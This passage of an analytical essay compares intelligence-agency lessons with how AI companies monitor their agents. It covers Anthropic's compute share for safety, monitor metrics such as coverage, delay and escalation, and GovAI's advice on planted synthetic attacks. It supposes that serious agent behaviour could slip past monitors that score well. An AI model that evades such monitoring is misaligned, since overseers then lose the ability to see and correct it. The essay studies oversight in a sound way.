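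**The lesson about spending more on collection than on analysis carries over only partly.** Intelligence agencies buy satellites to collect information, but an AI company's records are a by-product of work it wants done anyway. Its managers are more likely to favour agents whose output they can sell over monitors that rarely report anything. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety work, including research on alignment and interpretability. That figure does not show how much went to monitoring, and it excludes people's time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how researchers divide their time as one way of tracking whether oversight is keeping pace.

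The lesson about false confidence carries over fully. More information made Slovic's handicappers more confident but no more accurate, and a page of monitoring statistics could have the same effect on a company's directors. Infobae lists three measures that Anthropic uses: coverage, delay and the share of cases it escalates. A monitor could score well on all three and still miss most serious behaviour. GovAI reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is reassuring only if the employees had noticed more than the obvious cases.

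Synthetic attacks are a partial remedy, as planted messages would be for an intelligence agency. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of these attacks that reach a person and how long it takes to detect an attack. It warns that the share is informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.
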